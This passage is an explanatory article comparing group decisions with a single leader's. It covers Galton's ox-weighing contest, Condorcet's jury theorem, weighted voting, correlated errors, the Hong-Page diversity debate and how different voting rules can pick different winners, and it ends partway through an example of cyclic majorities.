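# Group Decisions versus a Single Leader: Crowds, Committees and AI Aggregation

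## What does it mean for a group to decide better than a leader?

In group decision-making, several people arrive at one choice. Juries vote, boards of directors deliberate, and forecasters average their estimates. The usual alternative is a single leader, who makes the final choice with or without advice from others. Economists, political theorists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied which does better. Much of their work concerns aggregation rules, such as majority vote or averaging, which turn several people's judgments, rankings or options into one result.

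The best-known case is a contest to guess the weight of an ox. *Vox Populi*, by the English statistician Francis Galton (1907), describes a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where entrants paid sixpence to guess what the ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The closest guesses won prizes. Galton discarded thirteen defective or illegible cards, which left 787. The median, or middle guess, was 1207 pounds, nine pounds (0.8 per cent) above the actual weight of 1198. In a later reply to a reader, Galton gave the mean as 1197 pounds.

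These figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found a letter in Galton's papers from the organiser giving the weight as 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, or 1197 pounds. The middle guess, number 394 of 787, was 1208. Galton's handwritten draft has the right median but the wrong weight, and he seems to have changed the last digit of the median instead of the weight when trying to fix the mismatch. The median was therefore off by 11 pounds, and the mean was exactly right. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, still give the old figures of 1198 and 1207.

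The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, yet their mean was exactly right. If 787 people guess independently and don't lean high or low as a group, their errors mostly cancel, and their mean will typically land within two or three pounds of the truth. Statistics explains the cancelling, but not why the entrants had no common lean. The result also comes from a single ox. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, suspect that selective attention accounts for much of the crowd's reputation, since people retell the successes.

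### Which individual did the crowd beat?

Half of the guesses fell below 1162 or above 1236 pounds, so about half of the entrants missed by 35 pounds or more. The crowd did very well compared with a typical entrant, whether its guess is taken as the mean or the median.

The winning guess was 1197, and exactly one person wrote it. The mean was as accurate as that guess, but the median was less accurate. Going by Galton's table of percentiles, roughly a tenth of the guesses, perhaps eighty cards, were closer to the true weight than the median was.

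If the organisers had wanted only one opinion, they would presumably have asked a respected local butcher. Nobody can say whether he would have come closer than the crowd, because the cards asked for names and addresses but not trades, so the butchers' guesses can't be identified. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that, judging by similar contests in Cornwall, the great majority of entrants were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle. If he was right, the contest mostly compared many experts with one expert, and it provides little evidence about whether the general public can outguess a butcher.

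"The crowd beat the individual" can mean three things, depending on whether the individual is the average member, the best member or a leader chosen beforehand. The best member is the most accurate one, and often nobody can identify that person until the results are in. Psychologists call it weak synergy when a group outperforms its average member and strong synergy when it outperforms its best one (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014, *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*).

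Beating the average member is easy, at least for a group that averages numbers. Suppose the true value of something is 12 and three people guess 10, 14 and 21. Their mean is 15, which is off by 3, so the group's squared error is 9. The members' own squared errors are 4, 4 and 81, or about 29.7 on average. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari set out the identity behind this, known as Page's diversity prediction theorem:

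(mean − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − mean)²

The last term measures how much the guesses differ from one another. Here it is about 20.7, and subtracting it from 29.7 gives the group's squared error of 9. Since a square is never negative, this term can't be either, so the mean's squared error can never be larger than the members' average squared error. This is true of any set of numbers, even uninformed guesses.

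This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the example, two of the three people (10 and 14, each off by 2) came closer than the group did. The mean looks good because the third person was so far off. The median is guaranteed to do at least as well as half of the members. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who guessed below the median is further away, and the same reasoning applies if the truth lies below it. Like the mean's guarantee, this holds however badly the members guess.

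Both guarantees apply to numbers that people write down and someone then combines. They don't cover a committee that talks for an hour and announces one figure, or a vote on a yes-or-no question. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic result in favour of majorities, does cover such votes, but it assumes that each voter is right more often than not.

Beating the best member is a much harder test, and for most purposes an unfair one. Among 787 guesses, at least one is likely to be very close, partly through luck. An organisation can't hire that person in advance because it doesn't know who it will be.

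An organisation chooses whether to pool everyone's guesses or appoint a leader before it knows the right answer, so the relevant comparison is with the leader it would actually have appointed. How hard that leader is to beat depends on how the organisation picks. If it draws a name by lot, the leader's expected error is the average member's error, and pooling beats that with almost no further assumptions. If it has long and relevant track records, the leader may come close to the best member. If it picks on a trait that has little to do with accuracy, such as confidence, the leader could be worse than average. Galton's contest did not test how accurate a leader chosen in any of these ways would be.

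### Questions of fact and conflicts of preference

The question of how much an ox weighs has a correct answer, but the question of whether a town should spend its surplus on a swimming pool or a library may not have one, even for someone who knows everything about both.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, describe two views of what voting is for. In the first, voters' preferences don't reflect any underlying truth about which candidates are better, and the purpose of voting is to find a compromise that serves the voters' combined welfare. In the second, some candidates really are better than others, each vote is a noisy estimate of their quality, and the purpose of voting is to infer that quality from all the votes.

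"Better than a leader" means something different in each case. On a question of fact, one can check whether the group's answer or the leader's came closer to the truth. In a conflict of preference, the leader's ranking isn't mistaken, because it only reflects what the leader wants. Voting theory calls a rule a dictatorship if the group's result always follows one person fixed in advance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists it as one aggregation rule among others. The term isn't a moral judgment. Such a rule might work very well for estimating the weight of oxen if the dictator is a good butcher, but applied to the pool and the library, it ignores what everyone else in the town wants.

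Galton conflated estimating a fact with settling differences in what people want. He thought the average entrant was about as fit to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues, which assumes that political issues have a correct answer, as the ox's weight does. But his argument for the median came from voting. He wrote that, under the principle of "one vote one value", the middle estimate is the voice of the people because a majority would condemn any other figure as too low or too high. That argument works even when there is no correct answer. If five committee members each have a preferred budget, a majority will find anything above the middle figure too high and anything below it too low. So one can defend the median as a fair settlement among people who want different things and, on unrelated grounds, as a decent estimate.

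The mathematical results that favour crowds mostly concern questions of fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, such theorems apply only when a decision can be correct or incorrect by a standard independent of the procedure used to reach it. Beliefs meet this condition, but it is controversial whether values and desires ever do.

Most decisions involve both questions of fact and conflicts of preference. A shared goal turns many apparent conflicts of preference into questions of fact about what serves the goal. For example, when two engineers both want a bridge to stand but disagree about the design, they disagree about a fact, although it may sound like a clash of preferences. But if the client wants a cheaper bridge and the residents want a quieter one, calculations about steel won't settle the disagreement. How much the members of a real organisation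 share a goal needs to be checked each time.

### The steps of a decision

Galton's entrants only had to guess a number of pounds, because someone else had chosen the ox and the question. Most decisions take more work. People have to propose options, and someone has to distil them, which means reducing many proposals or opinions to a few options or one statement. Someone then has to choose, and someone has to carry out the choice.

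The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided the process similarly, into initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing among them), implementation and monitoring (checking how well people performed). They added monitoring and had no separate step for distilling. In a large company, managers don't bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, so a manager who both proposed and approved projects could serve himself at the owners' expense. For this reason, they argued, such organisations give initiation and implementation to some people and ratification and monitoring to others. In a small firm where one or two people have all the relevant knowledge, it makes sense to let them do all four steps, provided they also own most of the firm and so bear the losses from their own mistakes.

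Fama and Jensen also explain why large groups delegate decisions. Relevant knowledge is spread among many people and is hard to pass on, which is a reason to let those people propose and act. And when a law or accounting firm has many partners, it is inefficient for all of them to ratify and monitor everything, even though they are all experts.

So "group" and "leader" are often labels for mixtures of the two. Suppose a chief executive asks forty employees for one idea each, has two deputies cut the list to three, and picks one. She is a single leader in that her choice is final. But the staff proposed the ideas, and the deputies may have settled more by dropping thirty-seven of them than she did by choosing among the remaining three. Similarly, a council might vote to build a bridge and hire an engineer, who then makes many smaller decisions that the councillors never vote on. If either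 arrangement does well, it isn't obvious whether the group or the individual deserves the credit, and the answer may differ from step to step.

### What people have meant by "hivemind"

The word "hivemind" suggests a group that thinks as one. People have applied it to at least three kinds of system, which use software at different steps.

One kind is the live voting swarm. In *Artificial Swarm Intelligence*, a white paper from the company Unanimous AI, Rosenberg and Willcox (2019) use "human swarms" and "hive minds" for networked people whom AI algorithms connect in real time. *Artificial Swarm Intelligence, a Human-in-the-Loop Approach to A.I.* describes an early version, the online platform UNU, which Rosenberg modelled on biological swarms. Participants jointly move a graphical puck on a screen towards one of several specified answers, according to IEEE, the engineers' professional association.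 Rosenberg and Willcox contrast this with votes, polls and surveys, which they think treat each person as a passive source of data. The method also differs from Galton's contest, whose entrants wrote their guesses on separate cards, "uninfluenced by oratory and the like". People pushing the same puck respond to one another as they go. That might help or mislead them, but the simple explanation that independent errors cancel no longer applies. Someone also supplies the possible answers in advance, so the swarm does little more than choose among them.

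The word is also used more loosely for AI summaries of what a group thinks. An AI mediator, for instance, is a language model that reads a group's opinions and drafts statements or options for the group to judge. *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI*, by Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, describes a related method that keeps live discussion and uses generative AI to link conversations among networked people, in groups of potentially unlimited size.

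Finally, "hivemind" can mean a team of AI models with no people in it. An ensemble combines the answers of several models, or of several runs of one model. The same three comparisons apply, with the ensemble measured against the average model, the best model and the model one would have picked beforehand. Evidence about one kind of hivemind doesn't automatically apply to the others.

### Better by what standard?

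When a question has a correct answer, the obvious standard is accuracy, measured as distance from the truth or as the share of correct answers. But some mistakes are worse than others. A jury that rarely errs, but always by convicting the innocent, may be worse than one that errs more often by acquitting the guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of jury theorems allows for this by giving each decision a value that depends on the true state of the world, then comparing procedures by their expected value.

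Two procedures can have the same expected value but differ in spread. Suppose an investment committee earns between 4 and 6 per cent every year, while a single manager loses 40 per cent in some years and gains 50 in others, and both average 5. A pensioner would prefer the committee, but a fund that places a hundred small separate bets and relies on a few very large gains might reasonably prefer the manager.

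Deciding better can also mean deciding faster or with less effort. A captain who sees a rock ahead has no time to poll the crew. An hour's meeting of ten people uses ten hours of work, and Meslec and colleagues count time and mental effort among the drawbacks of having a group collaborate on every judgment. When a decision is minor or easy to reverse, a small gain in accuracy may not justify the extra time and effort.

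The remaining standard is whether the people bound by a decision will accept it. Jury theorems exclude this by design, along with participation rights and democratic legitimacy. Acceptance matters in practice because someone has to carry out the decision, and people may work harder for a plan they had a say in than for a somewhat better one imposed by a leader. They may also think they were owed a say whatever the result.

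These standards can favour different procedures for the same decision, and some don't always apply. Accuracy has no meaning when members differ only in what they want. The value of outcomes still has meaning then, but only if members can agree on how to measure it, and that may be exactly what they disagree about.

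## When do many judgments beat one good judge?

Most of the theory on this question starts from a result that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. He considered a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. His jury theorem assumes that the voters are equally competent: each has the same probability p of picking the correct option, and p is above one half. It also assumes that their errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong doesn't make it any likelier that another is. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

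P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every k large enough to be a majority. With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right in 21.6 per cent of cases and exactly two in 43.2 per cent, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time.

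According to the theorem, P(n) rises towards certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that if 100,000 voters are each right only 51 per cent of the time, their majority is wrong roughly once in eight billion decisions. But if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters pushes the majority's accuracy towards zero, as Shapley and Grofman (1984) point out in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*.

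The gains are smaller in groups the size of a committee. If voters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among eleven is right about 75 per cent of the time, and among seventeen about 80 per cent. Seventeen voters therefore only match one leader who is right 80 per cent of the time, and it takes about forty to match a leader who is right 90 per cent of the time. An organisation that can find such a leader in advance gets the same accuracy with much less effort. But if it would otherwise have picked one of the seventeen at random, voting raises its accuracy from 60 to about 80 per cent.

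### Giving better judges more weight

The leader could also join the group. Suppose a leader who is right 80 per cent of the time votes with four colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time, and all five votes count equally. When the leader is right, the right answer wins if at least two colleagues are also right, which happens 82.1 per cent of the time. When the leader is wrong, at least three colleagues must be right, which happens 47.5 per cent of the time. Overall, the majority is right in 75.2 per cent of cases, which is worse than the leader alone, because any three colleagues can outvote the leader.

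An obvious fix is to give the leader more votes, and probability theory determines how many. Suppose that before anyone votes, options A and B are equally likely to be correct. If someone with accuracy p votes for A, that vote is p/(1 − p) times as likely if A is correct as if B is. When voters are independent, these ratios multiply. The group should therefore choose A if the product of the ratios for A's supporters is larger than the product for B's supporters. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each person's vote should have the weight

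w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Shapley found this rule in unpublished work, and Nitzan and Paroush published it a few years later in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the votes is right more often. A person's weight depends only on their own accuracy. Someone who is right exactly half the time gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their vote for A is evidence for B.

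In the group of five, the leader's weight is 1.386 and each colleague's is 0.405. Three colleagues together (1.216) can't outvote the leader, but all four can (1.622). So the leader's choice stands unless all four colleagues oppose it. This rule is right 80.5 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the leader alone.

The gain is so small because the colleagues rarely change the outcome. All four oppose the leader in only 4.6 per cent of decisions, and they are right in only 56 per cent of those. In every other case, the weighted vote matches the leader's choice. With only three colleagues, the best rule would be to always follow the leader. With ten, the weighted vote would be right 83.3 per cent of the time, while an equal vote, at 79.4 per cent, would be slightly worse than the leader.

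Weighting helps more when a group has several good judges. Shapley and Grofman consider five people, two of whom are right 90 per cent of the time and three 60 per cent. An equal vote is right 87.7 per cent of the time, less often than either of the best judges alone, while a weighted vote is right 92.7 per cent of the time. Under the weighted vote, the two best judges decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. Small changes in ability can also change which rule is best. For three people with accuracies of 55, 60 and 70 per cent, the best rule is to let the most accurate one decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 65 per cent, a simple majority becomes the best rule and is right 71.9 per cent of the time.

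Setting the weights requires knowing how accurate each person is on the kind of question at hand. Shapley and Grofman suggest using track records or, where there are none, combining the members' ratings of one another. Track records need to be long, because a person who is right 60 per cent of the time will still get sixteen or more out of twenty decisions right about 5 per cent of the time. With four such colleagues, the chance that at least one will look as good as the leader is nearly one in five. Mistaken weights can also be worse than equal ones. If the leader in the group of five is really right only 65 per cent of the time, letting the leader decide unless all four colleagues disagree gives the right answer 67.9 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for an equal vote.

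*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) gives a formal reason to count votes equally when little is known about the voters. The paper models experts whose choices are partly random, especially when the options look nearly equal. It compares each voting rule with an ideal rule that uses full knowledge of how the experts' information relates to the truth. If the experts' choices are random enough, simple majority has the smallest worst-case shortfall from that ideal.

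They also found that noisy experts can make a better team than perfectly rational ones. In their example, rational advisers tell a client to sell a stock whether the evidence against buying is mild or strong, so a hundred of them are no more informative than one. Noisier advisers sometimes say "buy", more often when the evidence against it is mild, so the split in their advice reveals how strong the evidence is. The average payoff for following one noisy adviser is 0.43, against 0.50 for a rational one. With ideal pooling, the noisy team reaches 0.51 and the rational team stays at 0.50. The noise helps only because the advisers say just "buy" or "sell", and it would be of no use if they all reported how confident they were.

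### Averaging numbers

When members estimate a quantity, the group can average their guesses, and the diversity prediction theorem guarantees that the mean does at least as well as the members' average. The proof takes a few lines. Let T be the true value, x one member's guess and m the mean of all the guesses. Each member's error has two parts:

x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives

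(x − T)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

Now average this over all the members. The middle term disappears, because the differences from the mean add up to zero and m − T is the same for everyone. Rearranging what is left gives

(m − T)² = average of (x − T)² − average of (x − m)²

This is the identity given earlier, and its last term is the variance of the guesses.

Greater diversity does not necessarily improve a group's estimate, because changing the guesses changes both terms on the right of the identity, the average individual squared error and the variance. In the earlier example, three people guess 10, 14 and 21 when the truth is 12, so the variance is 20.7 and the group's squared error is 9. If the third person guesses 30 instead, the variance rises to 74.7, but the average individual squared error rises even more, and the group's squared error increases to 36. If that person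 guesses 9, the variance falls to 4.7 and the group's squared error falls to 1. The first two guesses are each off by 2 in opposite directions, so their errors cancel and the group's error depends only on how far the third guess is from 12. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, argues that ability and diversity play unequal roles in this identity, and that the social scientist Scott Page made a basic mathematical error in using it to argue for diversity.

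The identity compares the group with its average member, so comparing the group with a leader requires further assumptions. Suppose the members' errors are independent, average out to zero over many questions and have variance s². The mean of n guesses then has an expected squared error of s²/n. A leader whose typical error is half that of a member has an expected squared error of s²/4, and so is as accurate as the mean of four members' guesses. A leader whose typical error is a third that of a member is as accurate as the mean of nine.

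### Errors that members share

These figures change a lot if members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two members have a correlation of r. Adding up n errors gives a total with variance ns² from the members individually, plus n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s² [r + (1 − r)/n]

As the group grows, the term containing n shrinks towards zero, but rs² stays the same. One can think of each member's error as a shared part, with variance rs², plus a private part. Averaging cancels only the private parts.

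If the correlation between members' errors is 0.3, five members are worth about 2.3 independent judges, ten are worth 2.7, and a crowd of any size is worth at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A leader whose typical error is 55 per cent as large as a member's is about as accurate as even an infinitely large crowd.

Correlation also affects whom a group should add. Suppose ten members have errors with a correlation of 0.3, and they consult an outsider who is only as accurate as they are but whose errors are unrelated to theirs. If they give the outsider's guess about 27 per cent of the weight and split the rest equally, the variance of the result is 0.27s², where s² is the variance of one person's errors. Adding more insiders instead could never reduce it below 0.3s². An ordinary average of all eleven guesses, however, would give the outsider only 9 per cent of the weight and lose much of this benefit.

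People can make the same errors without talking to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causes that can affect a whole group, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and heat or noise that makes everyone judge badly. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't stop them from all being misled by the same document. Discussion can create new shared errors by drawing people's guesses together. AI models can have correlated errors too.

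Copying a prominent colleague can also undo most of the benefit of a large group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model from the 1980s in which each voter follows an opinion leader with probability q and otherwise judges independently. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right 60 per cent of the time. When the leader is wrong, the share of correct votes in a large crowd is about 0.6 × (1 − q), which falls below half once q is greater than one sixth. Above that value, the majority of a very large crowd is right only when the leader is, so a million voters are as accurate as one person. When q is just above one sixth, most voters still judge independently, and the result may look like a genuine majority judgment.

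Dependence doesn't always make people err together. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, although nobody knows which. The other two are each right 90 per cent of the time, independently. A two-to-one majority is probably right, but a unanimous vote must be wrong because one voter always is. Following the majority gives the right answer 81 per cent of the time, and following it but choosing the opposite when the vote is unanimous raises that to 82 per cent. The case is artificial, but it shows why a group needs to know how its members' errors are related before it treats agreement as evidence.

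### Independence against competence

Dietrich and Spiekermann's main objection to Condorcet's theorem is also based on common causes. They imagine a government in late 2007 that asks many economists whether a recession is coming and doesn't let them confer. The economists all see the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret those figures with the same theories. If the evidence is misleading, most reasonable economists will be wrong together. Their judgments are independent only given the shared evidence, the shared theories and anything else that affects more than one of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann call these circumstances, together with the true answer, the decision problem.

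Condorcet's theorem needs independence and competence to hold in the same sense, either for a single problem or across many, and they rarely do. For a single problem, independence is plausible but competence is not. Economists may well be right more than half the time across all the yes-or-no questions they face, but they will usually be wrong on a question where the public evidence points the wrong way. Competence is more plausible when averaged over many problems, but then the errors are correlated, because nearly everyone is right on some problems and nearly everyone is wrong on others.

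Condorcet's jury theorem can fail badly when its assumptions don't hold. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half of all problems are easy and half are difficult. Each voter is right 99 per cent of the time on the easy ones and 49 per cent on the difficult ones, or 74 per cent overall. The majority of a large group is almost always right on the easy problems, but on the difficult ones it magnifies the voters' slight lean towards the wrong answer. By the theorem's formula for majority accuracy, a majority of 101 voters is right about 71 per cent of the time overall and a majority of 10,001 about 51 per cent, so a single voter would do better than either group.

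To rule out such cases, Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that voters are more often competent than incompetent, in a specific sense. For any margin e, voters must be at least as likely to face a problem on which their accuracy is 0.5 + e as one on which it is 0.5 − e. Problems on which they are right 70 per cent of the time, for instance, must be at least as common as problems on which they are right 30 per cent. The example with 99 and 49 per cent violates this, because it includes problems at 49 per cent but none at 51. They also assume that, for any given problem, all voters are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

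Given these assumptions, they prove that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". When groups decide by majority vote, a larger group is at least as likely to be right as a smaller one. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which voters are right more than half the time, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time. Suppose voters are right 70 per cent of the time on four fifths of problems and 30 per cent of the time on the rest. One voter is then right 62 per cent of the time, a majority vote of eleven about 75 per cent, and a majority vote in a group of any size at most 80 per cent.

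The theorem compares a large group with a smaller group of similar people, or with one of them, so it doesn't show that the group beats a leader who is better than its members. In the last example, a leader who is right 85 per cent of the time, perhaps thanks to private information, would be more accurate than a crowd of any size. Even the advantage of larger groups over smaller ones depends on the members being equally competent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if each new member is less able than the last, adding members can lower the majority's accuracy, in the worst case almost to that of a coin toss. One way to restore the advantage of size is to draw the whole group at random from a larger population, so that a bigger group no longer means adding weaker people to an existing team.

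It is also unclear how often voters find more problems easy than difficult. Organisations may send routine matters to one person and contested ones to a committee, which would give committees more than their share of misleading evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann see the dependence on easy problems as a reason for education and discussion, which can make a difficult problem easy. In their version, discussion can raise the limit on what a large group can achieve, provided that members share good evidence, whereas in Condorcet's it looks like a threat because it makes votes less independent.

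Both versions assume that people vote for the answer they believe in. In 1996 the economists Austen-Smith and Banks showed that this may be irrational even when everybody wants the right answer. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other jurors are evenly split. In that case half of them saw reason to acquit, which may be enough doubt to make acquittal right. So a juror who thinks the defendant guilty may vote to acquit, and if all the jurors reason this way, they will acquit someone they all think guilty. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the problem usually goes away if voters care even slightly about voting sincerely, because a single vote rarely decides the outcome.

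### Improving on the plain average

The simplest alternative to the mean is the median, which protects against wild guesses. If one of the three people who guessed 10, 14 and 21 mistakenly writes 210 for 21, the mean jumps from 15 to 78 but the median stays at 14. But when errors follow a bell curve and nobody makes a wild guess, a large group needs about 57 per cent more members for its median to be as accurate as its mean. The median also doesn't help when most members err in the same direction.

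Another option is to average only the better judges. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives some theoretical support for this in the case of votes, setting out when the best rule is a simple majority among only the most competent members. For example, if three members are right 90 per cent of the time and two are right 60 per cent, the best rule ignores the weaker two. A majority of the top three is right 97.2 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for a majority of all five.

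Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, ranked judges by a sign of ability, such as the accuracy of several recent judgments, and averaged the numerical estimates of the top five or so. In simulations and 90 existing datasets, these small crowds were accurate across a wide range of conditions. Averaging everyone's estimates and relying on the top-ranked judge alone each worked well in some settings and poorly in others.

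The formula for correlated errors helps explain why about five judges are enough. At a correlation of 0.3, averaging five people gives about four fifths of the improvement that an unlimited crowd would. Leaving out the rest therefore loses little accuracy, and if the five have squared errors about a third smaller than the average crowd member's, they beat the whole crowd, however large it is. Averaging five also limits the damage when a short record makes a mediocre judge look good, whereas an organisation that appoints one leader on the same record depends entirely on that person.

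Track records don't help when a question is unlike any the group has faced before. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a method that doesn't need them. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The group then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

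The method's best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 per cent answer yes and 35 per cent answer no. The people who answer yes have little reason to expect disagreement, and might predict that 80 per cent will say yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many people get it wrong, and might predict 66 per cent. The average prediction is then about 75 per cent for yes and 25 per cent for no. "Yes" is ten points less popular than predicted and "no" is ten points more popular, so the method picks "no", even though most of the group said yes.

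Prelec and his colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a simple majority vote and 24.2 per cent fewer than votes weighted by confidence. Confidence is a poor guide in the Philadelphia case because people who are wrong can feel as sure as people who are right.

The method relies on the minority having real knowledge. Suppose 5 per cent of a group believe a false rumour and correctly predict that only 5 per cent will agree, while everyone else has hardly heard of it and predicts 1 per cent. The rumour is then surprisingly popular, so the method picks it.

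### Diverse problem-solvers against the ablest

Voting and averaging combine answers that people already have, but a group may also have to search for an answer. For such searches, Hong and Page (2004) argued that "diversity trumps ability" in their much-cited paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They claimed that a team chosen at random from a large pool of capable people can do better than a team of the highest individual scorers.

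Their evidence was a computer simulation and a theorem. In the simulation, 2,000 positions lie around a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the position one step ahead, then four, then eleven, and moves whenever it finds a higher value. It stops when none of its three steps reaches a higher value. The solvers in a team take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped, until none can improve on the result.

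With step lengths of up to 12, teams of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56, and teams of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. The best solvers tended to use the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. The gap widened with step lengths of up to 20, which allow more variety. The teams of the best solvers then averaged 93.52, and the random teams averaged 96.08.

The scores of single solvers matter more for the choice between a group and a leader. In one typical run, the best solver averaged 87.3 on its own, well below either kind of team. But a team of ten has many more steps to try, and all its members recognise a better solution as soon as one finds it. A committee that can't agree on which plan is better lacks that shared recognition.

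The theorem has had a worse reception than the simulation. It assumes that solvers never make a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that at least one solver will move away from any solution that isn't the best, and that one solver is better on average than all the others. Its conclusion is that, for suitable group sizes, a randomly drawn group will beat a group of the best individuals.

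An example adapted from Romaniega shows why. Four solutions are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. One solver can get from the first to the second and from the third to the fourth, and another can only get from the second to the third. The first solver does better on average, but it gets stuck at the second solution if it starts at either of the two worst. Copies of it get stuck there too. Together, the two solvers always reach the best solution.

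The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. As stated, it allows two poor solutions to have the same value. One solver might then swap the first for the second and another might swap it back, so they could keep moving without making progress. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this.

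Thompson's objection that the theorem is trivial concerns its random draws, which need unlimited copies of every solver. In her illustration, each throw of a die picks one of six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a team with at least one copy of each solver, and by assumption all six together always succeed. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include at least fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of one solver, which sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares all six solvers with one. Page had suggested applying the theorem to hiring two hundred employees from a pool of thousands. Thompson replied that this would make sense only if an employer could clone its applicants.

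She accepted Hong and Page's simulation results but disputed their explanation. When she built the most diverse teams possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades.

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reviews the replies to Thompson. Page (2015) showed that the error in the theorem was easy to repair. Kuehn (2017) argued that Thompson's other objections do little to undermine how political theorists use the result, and later work found diverse teams that regularly beat random ones, contrary to her claim about randomness. Grim and colleagues also reran the simulation 1,000 times with teams of nine, and the random team won 97.6 per cent of the time. Romaniega sides with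 Thompson on the theorem, arguing that its assumptions build in the conclusion. He also proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity under assumptions he considers more realistic.

Grim and colleagues raise a different problem. The values around the circle are random, so a solver that does well on one circle has no advantage on the next, and the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. On one circle, all nine of the top solvers used the steps 4 and 12, and on the next two circles none of the top solvers used either. A real expert can be expected to do well on new problems of the same kind. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring positions similar in value, so that skill on one problem carried over to others, teams of the best solvers typically beat more diverse teams. The result also depended on how the team worked together and how many different step lengths were available. *Modeling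 cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, is more sceptical, concluding that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

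## What if the members want different things?

The theorems about juries and averages assume that there is a right answer. When members want different things, the group has to settle a conflict between their rankings, and different ways of counting the same rankings can give different results.

Suppose nine people at a software company must choose between rewriting their product (R), patching it (P) and buying a replacement (B). Four rank R first, P second and B third. Three rank B first, P second and R third. The other two rank P first, B second and R third.

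Under plurality, each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. Instant runoff drops the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to their next choice. Alaska and Maine use it in some elections, according to Stairs (2024), in *What Counts as the Best Way to Count Votes?*. Here P drops out and both its ballots go to B, which then beats R. The Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, so P gets 4 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 20. Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time. P beats R by five votes to four and B by six to three, and B beats R by five to four.

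| Method | R | P | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 4 | 2 | 3 | R |
| Instant runoff (votes in the final round) | 4 | out | 5 | B |
| Borda count (points) | 17 | 20 | 17 | P |
| Pairwise majority (contests won) | 0 | 2 | 1 | P |

Plurality ranks the options R, B, P, and pairwise majority ranks them in the reverse order, even though everyone voted honestly and the votes were counted correctly. "What the group wants" is undefined until someone chooses a rule, which is why the developers of the programming language Python had to settle on a voting method before voting on how to govern their project. Software that summarises a group's views also applies such a rule, even if nobody asked for one.

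There is a good case for P. Nobody ranks it last, whereas five of the nine members rank R last. P also beats each of the other options head to head, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner, so a group can't always choose this way.

### Majorities that go in circles

Condorcet noticed this himself. Take three people with these rankings:

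- Ann: R, P, B
- Ben: P, B, R
- Cara: B, R, P

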